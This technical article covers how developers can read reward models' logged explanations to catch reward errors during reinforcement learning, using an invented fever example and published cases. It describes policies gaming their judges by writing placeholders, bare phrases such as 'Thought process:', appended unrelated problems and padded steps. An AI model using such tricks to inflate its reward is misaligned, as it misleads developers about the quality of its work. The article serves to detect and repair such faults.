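# Reading reward models' logged explanations to find reward errors during training

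## Reward models that explain their scores, and what a training log keeps

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that scores the answers another language model writes during reinforcement learning. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The standard reward model returns only a number. Newer ones also write a short explanation of each score, which a developer can store during training.

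Reward models make mistakes, and the models trained on their scores tend to learn to exploit them. By reading the stored explanations, a developer might notice that the reward model is rewarding the wrong things, and stop or repair the run before the trained model has learned much from the mistake. This depends mainly on whether the explanation of a score reflects what caused it, which is not guaranteed.

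### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy. At each training step, the training software draws a batch of prompts and the policy writes responses to them, called rollouts. The reward model scores every rollout, and an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. The next step uses new prompts and the updated policy.

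Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the usual form of the goal. The policy should maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the price of drifting.

One common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for this algorithm in the open-source library TRL, sets out the calculation. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, eight by default, and each response receives an "advantage":

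advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, so training can reinforce a bad response if it scores better than the others in its group. TRL sets β to zero by default because several recent studies found that training works without the KL term, but this removes one constraint on a policy that is exploiting a flaw in its reward.

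Neither formula has a place for an explanation. Whatever a reward model writes about a response, the update uses only the number.

### How a scalar reward model learns its number

A scalar reward model is a language model with an added linear layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Its training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better of the two. Developers usually fit the model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

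P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A is the response that people chose, training minimises −log P(A beats B), summed over all the pairs. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the model gives the human choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the probability is 12% and the loss is about 2.13, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

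The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and a score from such a model has no natural unit. More importantly, the formula leaves out people's reasons for their choices. Someone may have preferred A because it gave the correct dose of a drug, but the model may pick up from the same pair that A was longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, lists a bias toward longer responses among the method's limitations, along with "scalar collapse", in which every dimension of quality is reduced to one number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) similarly criticize the single number as opaque in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

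### How a generative reward model reaches a verdict

A generative reward model reads a prompt and one or two responses, writes a text about them, and ends with a score or a preference. The text is the rationale, and the score or preference used in training is the verdict. A model that does this from instructions alone, without special training for the task, is usually called a judge.

Generative reward models turn their written judgments into rewards in different ways. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model compares two responses in writing, and a fixed parsing rule extracts the preferred one from the text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a variant in which the reward is the model's confidence, measured as the log-probability it assigns to the verdict token, such as the letter A. Pan and colleagues also classify as generative some models that output only the probability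 of a word such as "yes" or "no". A log of those outputs, like a log of scalar scores, contains no explanations to read.

*IRPM* (2026) deals with scoring a single response. The model samples a critique and then a score, so a second pass over the same response can produce a different critique and a different score. A developer who wants to inspect a run afterwards but didn't store the original critique can't recover it by running the model again.

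Many generative reward models work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *CDRRM* (2026), the reward function takes a rubric made for the given prompt as an additional input, so a question about fever and a question about Python have different criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward model returns a structured record with a separate credit for each criterion. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts the model to propose its own rubric before it decides, so a reader can check both the criteria and how the model applied them. Without a rubric, the model relies on the general sense of quality it gets from its training and prompt.

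How far a reader should trust these explanations depends partly on what the training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trains its reward model to produce valid output and to match the credits that several stronger models gave, but does not supervise the free-form reasoning. Lai and colleagues report that developers generally train and test generative reward models on their verdicts alone. A model can do well under such training while giving poor reasons, or reasons that it does not use to reach its verdict.

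The order of the rationale and the verdict also matters, because a language model writes its output from left to right. The rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first, and even then it may not. In the output format that *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) lists for its judges, the selected response comes before the reason, so the written reason cannot have influenced the choice.

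### The log record

The table shows one invented record from a training log, as it might look under each type of reward model. The rubric has six equally weighted criteria. One is "says when to see a doctor", and the judge gives credit for any mention of a doctor.

| Field | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 140 | 140 |
| Prompt | I have had a fever since yesterday. What should I do? | The same |
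| Response | Rest and drink plenty of water. Any doctor will have seen a hundred fevers like this one, and most pass within days. | The same |
| Verdict | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Rationale | Does not exist | Five of six criteria met. "Says when to see a doctor": met, the answer mentions a doctor. |
| Rubric | Does not exist | The six criteria, in the wording the judge received |
| Judge version | Checkpoint of the reward model | Judge model, plus the prompt it ran with |

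The middle column shows only a fairly high score, which gives a developer no reason to look twice. A developer who happens to read the response may notice that it never says when the patient should seek care, but can't tell from the score how the judge treated that omission. The right-hand column shows how the judge arrived at 0.83, or five sixths, and half a line of it is enough to reveal the mistake. The correct score was four sixths, or 0.67.

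Even a reward difference of one sixth may do harm under GRPO. Suppose the policy wrote four answers to this prompt, each of which actually meets four criteria, and only this one mentions a doctor. The rewards are 0.83, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67. With the sample standard deviation, the answer that mentions a doctor gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. A correct judge would have scored all four alike, which would have made every advantage zero, so the advantages in this group come entirely from the judge's mistake.

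The last field in the table is easy to forget. If someone changes the judge's prompt at step 200, verdicts from before and after the change aren't comparable, and a jump in the average reward may come from the judge rather than the policy.

Ordinary training software does not keep the full record by default. TRL's standard charts mostly summarize each batch, with figures such as mean reward, its standard deviation and mean response length, and logging of the responses themselves is off by default. A custom reward function in TRL must return a list of numbers, one per response, so a judge's rationale is lost unless the developer passes it to a separate function, log_extra, which adds a column to the table of responses. NVIDIA's instructions for collecting rollouts describe rows that hold the input, the response and a reward between 0.0 and 1.0, which is close to the middle column above.

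The number of responses the software records also matters. verl, another open-source training library, labels each trace with the training step, the prompt's identifier and the rollout number, according to its *Trace Function Usage Instructions*. It traces everything by default, but a developer can choose to trace a random subset. In the instructions' example, four workers each pick five prompts with four rollouts apiece, which makes 80 traces per step. Over a thousand steps that would still be 80,000 records, and a fault confined to a rare type of prompt might hardly appear among them.

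### The errors to look for

A systematic misjudgment is an error that the reward model makes repeatedly on responses of one kind. Marioriyad and colleagues review several that researchers have documented in language-model judges: a preference for longer responses, for the response that comes first in the prompt, and for text the judge wrote. A repeated error matters more than isolated ones because it pushes the policy in a consistent direction, and so acts as an unwritten criterion.

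Criterion misreading, as in the doctor case, happens when the reward model applies a written criterion in a sense its author did not intend. A plain scalar model has no written criterion to misread, although it may well have learned to favor the word "doctor" from its preference pairs. Better wording is only a partial fix. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* stresses that a reward also depends on how reliably the model carries out the rubric, and reports that moderately sized models often struggle with complex instructions.

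Reward hacking also involves the policy, which raises its reward through flaws in the reward while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, which captures what the developers want and can't be observed directly, from the proxy reward used in training. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves the policy toward outputs that do well on the proxy but worse on the true objective. It has an onset, the training step at which it begins by some stated measure, whereas a misreading can be present in a judge from the first step without consequence. In the invented run, the onset might be the step at which stray references to doctors start to spread through the health answers. Scalar and generative logs would both show the same rise in average reward from there, although the answers still wouldn't tell patients when to see a doctor.

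### Sound reasons and faithful reasons

The rationale in the table exposes the judge's error only if the judge actually gave credit for the mention of a doctor. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output). They consider it dangerous to confuse the two.

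For reward logs, a slightly stricter notion than plausibility is useful. A rationale is sound if it gives the right reasons for the verdict, the ones that people or a reference judgment would give. It is faithful if it names what in fact moved the verdict, whether or not that was a good reason. (Marioriyad and colleagues ask more of a "faithful judge", which must also base its verdicts on content alone. In the sense used here, a judge that openly reports a bad reason has written a faithful rationale.)

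A good answer to the fever question might recommend a doctor's visit if the fever lasts more than three days. The judge credits the criterion and writes that the answer gives a clear threshold for seeking care. This rationale is sound, and if the threshold earned the credit, it is also faithful and the reward works as its author hoped. If the judge instead gives the credit to any long answer, the log contains the same sentence, which is still sound but no longer faithful. The developer reads it, agrees and moves on, while the policy learns to write long answers.

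For the answer in the table, the judge writes that the criterion is met because the answer mentions a doctor. No physician would accept that reason, so the rationale is unsound. If the judge did give credit for the mention, the rationale is faithful, and the developer can use it to identify the error and rewrite the criterion to require a threshold. If the judge gave credit for length instead, the rationale is also unfaithful. The developer still learns that something is wrong, but fixes a criterion that wasn't the cause, and the judge continues to favor long answers.

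The sentence in the log can be identical whether it is faithful or not. A careful reader can judge whether a rationale is sound, but checking whether it is faithful takes an intervention, such as deleting the word "doctor" from the answer, keeping the length the same, and scoring it again. Even this gives only indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Comparison with a reference answer doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues, it favours plausibility over a true account of the model's reasoning.

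Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can be wrong and still explain faithfully how it went wrong. Such an explanation is valuable to a developer reading a training log, and it can reveal faulty reasoning even when the verdict is right. Lai and colleagues, who also measured how often right verdicts come with unsound reasons, give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, and the other is clinical and cold. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response but gives the bulleted list as its reason. Checking the verdict against the correct label would miss this error. If the list did decide the verdict, the policy may learn to use bulleted lists when responding to people in distress.

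## How a log of rationales is searched for a reward error

One odd rationale may be an isolated mistake. Before changing anything, a developer needs to know whether the judge keeps giving the same bad reason and whether that reason affects the reward. The developer first chooses records, reads a batch of them, tags the rest, and plots how often each reason appears over the run. The developer then checks the suspect claims, tests the cause, and chooses a repair.

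Published accounts describe most of these steps separately, usually as applied to the policy's responses rather than the judge's rationales. The combined procedure and the test that confirms the cause are reconstructions.

The fever case is an example, with invented numbers. A run has reached step 200. At each step the judge scores eight answers to each of 50 health questions, so the log holds 80,000 records. Each rubric has six parts, as before, and the developer doesn't yet know that any mention of a doctor earns the credit for "says when to see a doctor".

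### Choosing the records

At a minute per record, reading the whole log would take more than 1,300 hours. The highest-scoring records are the best place to start, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason for this. They begin with a known result about training with a KL penalty. If training reaches its optimum, then

trained policy(y | x) ∝ reference policy(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

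so a response's probability grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference policy's responses have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks some of them wrongly. The average true quality after training is then

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ( β (e^(1/β) − 1) )

where q(u) is the true quality of the responses that the reward model scores at u. The factor e^(u/β) makes errors at the top count for far more than errors at the bottom. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight, and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. A heavier penalty evens this out: with β = 1 the top tenth carries 15%. Zhang and colleagues also computed what happens when a reward model ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly and misgrades the rest. The trained policy still comes close to the best possible win rate once it has moved a moderate distance from the reference model.

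Rubrics also seem to be least accurate when comparing the best responses. On 1,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues checked whether scores from rubrics written by GPT-4.1 matched a reference model's overall preferences. The scores picked the preferred response in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, so in some of these failures the rubric gave two good responses the same score rather than preferring the worse one.

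Two groups that train with rubrics already examine the highest-scoring responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline analysis of rollouts with anomalously high rewards. In *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), software automatically selects the highest-scoring response to each prompt at every training step. It examines only the criteria that earned the response credit, because a policy gains nothing from the others.

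A sample of top-scoring responses will mostly miss good responses that the judge scored too low. Checking where a second judge disagrees can reveal scores that are too low as well as too high. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical answers. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when the majority did not on 10.3% of the criteria, and the reverse happened on 6.8%.

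The sample should also include both early and late steps, because a reason that has become more common since the run began may be one the policy has learned to trigger. In the doctor example, the developer takes 100 records from the highest-scoring tenth of records in steps 151 to 200 and 100 from the highest-scoring tenth in steps 1 to 50. A stronger judge then regrades 2,000 random records, and the developer adds 100 on which it did not give a credit that the training judge gave.

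### How many records are enough

Suppose an error affects a share p of the records, and the rationale mentions the cause in a share a of those. This second share is the naming rate. A random record contains a telling rationale with probability pa, and n random records contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − pa)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 divided by pa. The table takes an error that affects 5% of the records.

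| Naming rate a | Telling rationales, pa | Records for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row, where the naming rate is zero, would apply to a judge that rewards length and never mentions it. The developer could read all 80,000 rationales without finding the cause, so the naming rate of real judges has to be measured experimentally.

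The formula is somewhat optimistic even when a is well above zero. It assumes that records are independent, but eight answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so a developer should take only one answer per question where possible. It also counts every telling rationale in the sample as found, although a reader may overlook one or dismiss it as an isolated mistake. At pa = 1%, the chance that 300 records contain at least three telling rationales is only about 58%.

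Choosing records well raises p, which reduces the number of records a developer needs. If an error is twice as common among the top-scoring records as in the whole log, and is equally likely to appear in the judge's rationale when it occurs, that number falls by about half.

### Naming the reasons and tagging the rest

The developer reads 60 of the 300 chosen records and writes down the judge's reason for each credit. For the doctor criterion, three reasons recur: the answer gives a threshold for seeking care, it lists warning signs, or it mentions a doctor. A language model can now search the rest of the log for these reasons.

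*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a usable format for such tags, although it was designed for reasoning models' mistakes rather than judges' rationales. A language model read failed solutions, alongside the correct answers where these existed, and listed the errors, about 250 per subject. Each entry has a description of fewer than 25 words, a keyword, and details for checking whether the error is present. A classifier first picks the keywords that apply to a new solution, then checks only the entries under those keywords.

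In this format, the description of the doctor tag might be "gives credit because the answer mentions a doctor", with "doctor" as the keyword. The details would have the tagging model apply the tag only if the rationale cites no symptom, temperature or length of time.

Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to running the whole search on judges' own explanations. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they tested the policy on a fixed set of questions and collected the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three reference judges rejected. This gave them 53,447 cases. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the three opposing explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model sorted these sentences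 into six types.

In the most common type of mistake, with 32.9% of the cases, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted one. In another 21.1%, the judge checked only that the response touched on the right topic, roughly as in the doctor example. GPT-5.4 was told not to mention the subject matter, so that its sentences would describe only the structure of each mistake. This makes cases from different fields comparable, but a developer who wants to fix one criterion also needs to know that the judge gave credit for the word "doctor".

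The diagnoses rely on the training judge's own explanation of its verdict, which may not reflect how it reached that verdict. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three reference judges, so it was explaining errors it had helped to define.

Software for reading large numbers of transcripts exists, mainly for AI agents. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* reports that teams use its Docent software to compare a model's behavior across checkpoints or training steps. Transluce also reports that some users monitor reinforcement learning rollouts with it to find unwanted behavior. In the workflow that Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes, a judge names the main failures in each transcript, and the software groups them into narrower and narrower categories until each is specific enough to act on. A developer could presumably load a judge's rationales instead of agent transcripts, although these pages don't describe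 that use.

Other methods leave more of the work to people. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* presents an interactive display of agent actions in which a person, rather than a language model, decides whether something is reward hacking. For METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), researchers found examples in agent transcripts through human labeling, keyword searches and investigations of anomalous scores. In the invented run, a keyword search for "doctor" would be a quick first check, but it would also return every rationale that cites a proper threshold.

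Developers need to check automatic tags by hand, especially for rare reasons. Suppose a reason appears in 1% of the records, and the tagging model correctly tags 90% of these but also wrongly tags 3% of the others. Only about 23% of the tagged records would contain the reason, so a plot of unchecked tags would mostly show the tagging model's mistakes.

### Following a reason through the run

Once the tags are reliable, the developer can plot how common each reason is, by training step and by reward. The invented log gives these shares of records:

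| Steps | "Mentions a doctor", all records | "Mentions a doctor", top-scoring tenth | "Gives a threshold", all records | "Gives a threshold", top-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 2% | 3% | 30% | 45% |
| 51–100 | 3% | 6% | 31% | 46% |
| 101–150 | 9% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 151–200 | 21% | 46% | 24% | 31% |

Both reasons are more common among the top scores because either one adds a sixth to the reward, so the useful comparison is between the two. At first, each is 1.5 times as common in the top tenth as in the whole log. By the last 50 steps, the mention of a doctor is 2.2 times as common there, while the threshold is only 1.3 times as common. The judge hasn't changed, so the policy must be writing different answers, and the ones that merely mention a doctor are scoring higher.

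The denominator used to calculate each error type's share affects whether a growing number of errors is visible. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the mix of error types barely changed over training, even in the runs where the number of errors grew. In those runs, a chart of each type as a share of all errors would have looked flat, while shares of all records, as in the table, would have shown the growth.

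A rising curve doesn't prove that the judge is wrong, because the policy may have learned to meet the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues report a real case similar to the doctor example. Their medical rubrics included criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider. The share of these criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% over training, the largest rise of any category. But when judges rated the responses without a rubric, the average safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7. The responses apparently did include the disclaimers, but the judges didn't find them any safer for it. A developer who saw this curve would have to read the responses to tell whether the fault was in the judge or the criterion.

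### Checking the claims and testing the cause

The developer now compares the rationales with the answers. In 44 of 50 late records tagged "mentions a doctor", the answer doesn't explain when to seek care. The other six answers do, and the judge merely described them badly. The developer also checks 50 late records tagged "gives a threshold" and finds nine whose answers contain no threshold. The rationales in those nine records are false, which the developer can discover only by reading the answers.

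These two checks give a rough estimate of the naming rate. Steps 151 to 200 contain 20,000 records. If the samples are representative, the judge attributed a wrong credit to a mention of a doctor in about 3,700 of these, and to a threshold that doesn't exist in about 860. If the mention of a doctor caused both kinds of error, and there are no further errors under other tags, the naming rate is 81%. At that rate, the developer could have found the problem much earlier. In the first 50 steps, about 1.8% of the records would have had a rationale that named the mention of a doctor, so a random sample of 100 would have had an 83% chance of containing at least one.

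So far the cause is only a guess based on what the judge wrote. Answers that mention a doctor may also be longer or more formal, and the judge may be responding to length or formality instead. An edit-and-rescore test separates these possibilities by changing one feature of a response and scoring it again. The developer takes 40 late answers that received the credit without giving a threshold, makes two edited versions of each, and has the same judge score all three versions with the same prompt.

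| Version of the answer | Credited by the judge, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37 |
| Sentence about the doctor replaced by a neutral one of the same length | 5 |
| Sentence about the doctor kept, as many words cut elsewhere | 36 |

The unchanged answers need rescoring because the judge's verdicts can vary between passes. Here, rescoring alone removed three of the 40 credits. Replacing the sentence removed another 32, while shortening the answers made almost no difference. The mention of a doctor therefore adds about 0.8 × 1/6, or 0.13, to the reward in these answers.

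An edit may change more than the developer intended, for example by breaking the flow of the text, so it's wise to try the reverse as well. The developer adds "any doctor will have seen this before" to 40 answers that didn't get the credit, and the judge credits 31 of them. When the developer adds a neutral sentence of the same length instead, the judge credits only three.

The test can also reveal causes that the judge never names, but the developer first has to suspect them from something other than the rationales, such as the responses or a second judge.

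Mahmoud and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. They stop at the diagnosis and leave controlled interventions, such as changing the weights of the criteria, to later work.

### Choosing the repair

If the judge misapplies one criterion, the obvious fix is to reword it, for example as "states a symptom, temperature or length of time at which the patient should see a doctor". Zhang and colleagues rewrote rubrics before training by having GPT-4.1 compare strong responses and turn the differences into criteria. In the health domain, the most common change was to require an explicit statement or justification. Policies trained with the original health rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, while those trained with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of strong responses won 34.4%. With the refined rubrics, the decline caused by overfitting the reward also began later.

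Rewording a criterion can have unintended effects. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were instructed that a response need not include every example listed after words like "such as" or "including". Under that rule, adding "such as a high fever or a stiff neck" to make a criterion clearer also allows a response to meet the criterion by including only one of the two.

If the judge is too generous with many criteria, it makes more sense to change its prompt, for instance by asking it to quote the passage that meets each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also gives the judge only the context needed for each criterion, to prevent unintended shortcuts, and replaces the judge with a deterministic check where possible.

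A better judge model costs more but may be worth it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-OSS-120B gave about one seventh as many incorrect credits as GPT-4o-mini. The two models made nearly the same types of error, so a vague criterion would probably still need rewording.

The last option is to add a new term to the reward. Huang and colleagues looked at rollouts with anomalously high rewards, identified recurring tricks, and wrote a rule against two of them: praising the user's question at the start, and praising the response itself. A response that does either gets a score of zero. The rule counts "This is a great question" as praise, but not a remark that artificial intelligence is an interesting field. Huang and colleagues added the rule to the later stages of training, and report that it prevented sudden spikes in reward and allowed longer runs. Their judges' output format has a field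 for a written reason beside each score, but they mention only rollouts and rewards when describing how they found the tricks.

Li and colleagues make such repairs during the run. A language model compares the top response with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote beforehand. If the response seems to exploit a criterion, the model either rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and breaking a prohibition reduces the whole reward to zero. Only their method, of those they compared, kept improving its win rate against the reference answers over 300 training steps. It is an exception to the criticism in *RubricArmor* (2026) that existing methods leave the defects in place. *RubricArmor* itself repairs rubrics before training starts.

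In Li and colleagues' method, the model that makes the repairs sees the prompt, the criteria and the two answers, but not the judge's rationales. The results are good evidence for revising criteria in light of what the policy does, and Huang and colleagues' experience also supports this. Neither shows how much a developer gains from also reading the judge's rationales.

Whichever repair the developer chooses should be tested on good answers as well as bad ones, because a stricter criterion may also exclude answers that deserve credit. If the rule sets the reward to zero, such a mistake removes all the reward the policy would have received for the answer. In the doctor example, only two of the 40 answers without a threshold receive credit under the reworded criterion, while 38 of 40 answers with a threshold do.

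The policy has already learned to mention doctors. Under GRPO, the repair removes the reward for this habit but doesn't necessarily penalize it, since eight equally good answers that all lack a threshold now get an advantage of zero. It's safer for the developer to return to the checkpoint from step 100, before the habit had spread, and continue training with the new wording than to hope that answers with a threshold gradually become more common.

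## Reports from real training runs

Unlike the developer in the fever example, who began with the judge's rationales, most teams that describe real exploits first saw something odd in a chart of reward, test accuracy or response length, and then read the policy's responses. It is harder to tell how much the judge's own text helped them.

### Judges that supplied the missing answer

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose research ideas. The model received a research question from a published paper and had to suggest a method for answering it. A judge compared the suggestion with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the methods matched and 0 if they didn't.

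The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs, or passes through the training questions, then rose sharply and levelled off near 1.0 by epoch 11. It rose because the policy had learned to write placeholders such as "... your answer here ...", which resemble the blank template in its own instructions, and not because its ideas had improved. The judge could see the question and the abstract, so while reasoning about the response it filled in the missing idea itself, and then found that this idea matched the abstract.

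The low starting point helps explain why the change was so sudden. If one placeholder scores 1 and the other seven answers in its group score 0, only the placeholder becomes more likely. The run also had no KL penalty.

Salimi and colleagues found the cause by manually inspecting training samples that had received the full reward. They don't say at which epoch they did this. Their reward curve extends to the plateau, so the policy had probably switched almost entirely to placeholders by the end of the run. Reading a few full-reward samples around epoch 6, when the curve first turned upward, would have been enough to see the problem.

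Anyone who read one of these responses would know that it didn't deserve a 1, but not why it got one. The scoring software might, for example, have given full marks to any answer it couldn't parse. The judge's reasoning would show why, because it contains a research idea that appears nowhere in the response. This is close to the best possible case for reading rationales, since the error occurs in the rationale itself.

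Salimi and colleagues describe what the judge did in its reasoning, which suggests that they read the reasoning, but they don't say they did. Their appendix includes the placeholder response without the judge's text. The only judge discussion they print is condensed and concerns an ordinary proposal about estimating mutual information.

To fix the cause, Salimi and colleagues revised the instructions to tell the judge not to create an idea of its own if the response is only a placeholder. They also replaced the single judge with three copies of a language model, two that debate the match and one that reads the debate and gives the verdict. They tested each version on 177 proposals from earlier runs, including some that had exploited the judge, which seven experts had labeled. The share of credited proposals that deserved the credit was 85% with a single judge and 100% with the final version.

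That result is less certain than it looks. The final judge credited only 30% of the good proposals, compared with 49% for the single judge. Together with its reported accuracy of 78%, this implies that it credited about 17 of the 177 proposals in each pass. Even if all 17 credits were correct, the true share of undeserved credits could be as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level. Salimi and colleagues also chose among more than fifty judge prompts using the same 177 proposals, so the chosen prompt's score probably overstates its performance somewhat.

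*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in a run where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each of the policy's responses against a reference answer. Training collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the reference model surging. The responses turned out to be only opening phrases, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge was accepting as correct.

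In this run, the length and KL curves showed that something was wrong, and the responses showed what the exploit was. The judge may not have written any rationales. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues print for general-purpose judges requires a YES or NO answer and forbids any explanation. If the judge in the collapsed run had the same instructions, its log contained no more explanation than a scalar reward model's.

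Zhao and colleagues then tested how widespread the fault was. They submitted ten responses that contained no answer, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Only some of the judges write reasons. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the questions in a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Judge | What it is told to write | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one phrase on one set |
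|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | YES or NO | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reasoning, then a verdict; majority of five | 50.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | YES or NO | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, then a verdict; majority of five | 40.4% | 91.3% |
| General-Verifier | Reasoning, then a verdict | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Omni-Judge | The student's answer, a verdict, then a justification | 14.3% | 54.1% |
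| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | YES or NO | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Writing reasons made the larger Qwen model somewhat more reliable on average and the smaller one much less reliable. The comparison also changes the number of votes, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference. A developer can't assume that a judge is harder to fool because it writes an explanation, but the explanation may still make the error easier to find. Omni-Judge has to copy out the student's final answer before it gives a verdict. If it accepts "Thought process:", which contains no answer, the final-answer field must be empty or invented, and a simple program could search a log for such records.

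Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, sharply reduced the error in mathematics. The larger Qwen model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the grade-school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions. The judge may sometimes solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the reference, much as the other judge completed the placeholders. The test fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Reading the judge's reasoning could help confirm it.

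To fix this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labeled it wrong. They added these sentences to 160,000 existing examples and trained a new judge, Master-RM-7B, on the combined set. It accepted almost none of the empty responses, although none of the ten phrases appeared in the added examples. Most of this improvement came from the existing examples, however. A model of the same size trained on those alone accepted 1.1% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% for the model both started from. Master-RM-7B also agreed well with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

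### A reward model that graded another problem

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which check mathematical solutions step by step. They compared one that gives only a final verdict on the answer, one that also marks each step as correct or incorrect, and one that writes a rationale before marking each step. They used each as the reward for a policy that solved mathematics problems.

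In the first runs, the two versions that mark steps were giving the policy full reward within 50 to 100 training steps. The verdict-only version seemed to work until about training step 400 and then failed suddenly. In each case, accuracy on competition problems with known answers dropped to near zero while the training reward reached its maximum. This contradiction was the warning sign, and it was visible only because mathematics problems have answers that don't depend on the reward model.

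The policy's outputs showed that, after attempting the assigned problem, it added a second, unrelated problem that it could solve. In the example that Rahman and colleagues print, the assigned problem is about the length of a walk, and the correct answer is 204. The policy answers 2.5, then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −½, and receives a reward of 1.0. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the reward model was grading the added problem.

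They print the response and its score, but not the reward model's text. In the version that writes rationales, this text should show where the grading went wrong. If the rationales discuss only the matrix, the reward model was no longer grading the assigned problem. If they also approve the faulty steps about the walk, it was missing mathematical errors too, and making it ignore the matrix wouldn't be enough. Deleting the added problem and rescoring the response could also separate these possibilities, by showing whether the wrong answer still earns a 1.

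Rahman and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and added a rule that a response earns a reward only if it contains exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Under this rule, the policy whose reward model wrote rationales solved an average of 47.4% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the true answers. The reward model was evidently good enough to be useful once the policy could no longer stray from the problem.

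Writing rationales improved the reward in these later runs. On three of the benchmarks, the version with rationales led to an average accuracy of 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for the version that only marks steps and 33.5% for the verdict-only version. But the rationales gave no protection against the added problems, and the version with them was exploited hundreds of steps earlier than the verdict-only version.

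### Correct explanations and a faulty formula

Rahman and colleagues found two more exploits when they used the marks for individual steps in the reward. In one formula, the reward for a properly formatted solution was

0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose a solution reaches the wrong answer because of one bad step. With five steps in all, it earns 0.32. If the policy splits the four good steps into 19 smaller ones, the same solution earns 0.38. Under GRPO, even this small difference can favor the longer solution.

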